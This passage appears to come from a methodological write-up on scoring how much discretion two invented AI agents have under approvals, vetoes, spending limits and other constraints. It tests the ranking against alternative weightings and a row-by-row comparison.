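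Changing several weights together is a harder test. All the scores in the next table give instructed constraints full credit.

| Assumption | Approval | Veto | Spending limit | Other | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.081 |
| All equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Inattentive manager | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.316 |
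| Weak manager, strong rules | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.267 |

The third set takes its approval weight from Anthropic's test, in which people refused about 14 percent of the planted commands. B still scores lower, but only slightly. The last set reverses the order. Someone who thinks the manager stops little and A's reports, rules and end dates stop a lot should conclude that A has less discretion.

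A coder with no opinion about the weights can let each of the four weights take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. B then has less discretion than A for 66 percent of the possible sets of weights, so the conclusion depends on the weights. The 66 percent isn't the probability that B is more constrained, because many of the sets are implausible, such as those that give a report more effect than a required approval.

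Comparing the agents row by row is more informative. In every row of the coding sheet, B has either approval or a veto, and A has at most one constraint. If approval and the veto each restrict an agent at least as much as any of A's seven constraints, B has no more freedom than A in any row, so B's score is no higher than A's, whatever the exact weights.

This comparison also removes the need to decide how much each action type matters. The formula counts paying an invoice and editing a record equally, which is hard to defend. But if B has no more freedom than A in any row, B can't score above A even if payments get ten times the weight of record edits.

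However, the row-by-row result depends on enforcement. If instructed constraints get no credit, B has no constraint left on dropping a supplier or cancelling an order, while A still has an appeals procedure for the first and a time limit for the second. B remains lower on average, but a firm that cared mainly about keeping its suppliers could reasonably prefer A.

Two agents with different jobs don't share rows, so the coder can't compare them this way. The coder has to rely on the scores instead and publish the range of scores under several sets of weights. If the agents' order changes depending on the weights, the evidence isn't enough to rank them.

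The coder should fix the values of q in advance, like the weights, and publish the coding sheet with the results. For the two invented agents, the published statement could read:

Each agent decides 8 of its 20 action types. The original index gives A less discretion than B (0.20 against 0.31) because A has more kinds of constraint. B has less discretion than A when coverage is counted, both by uses (0.20 against 0.26) and by multiplication with the assumed weights (0.08 against 0.35). B still has less if instructed constraints get no credit (0.22 against 0.37). A has less discretion than B if B's manager approves every request without reading it and never uses the veto.
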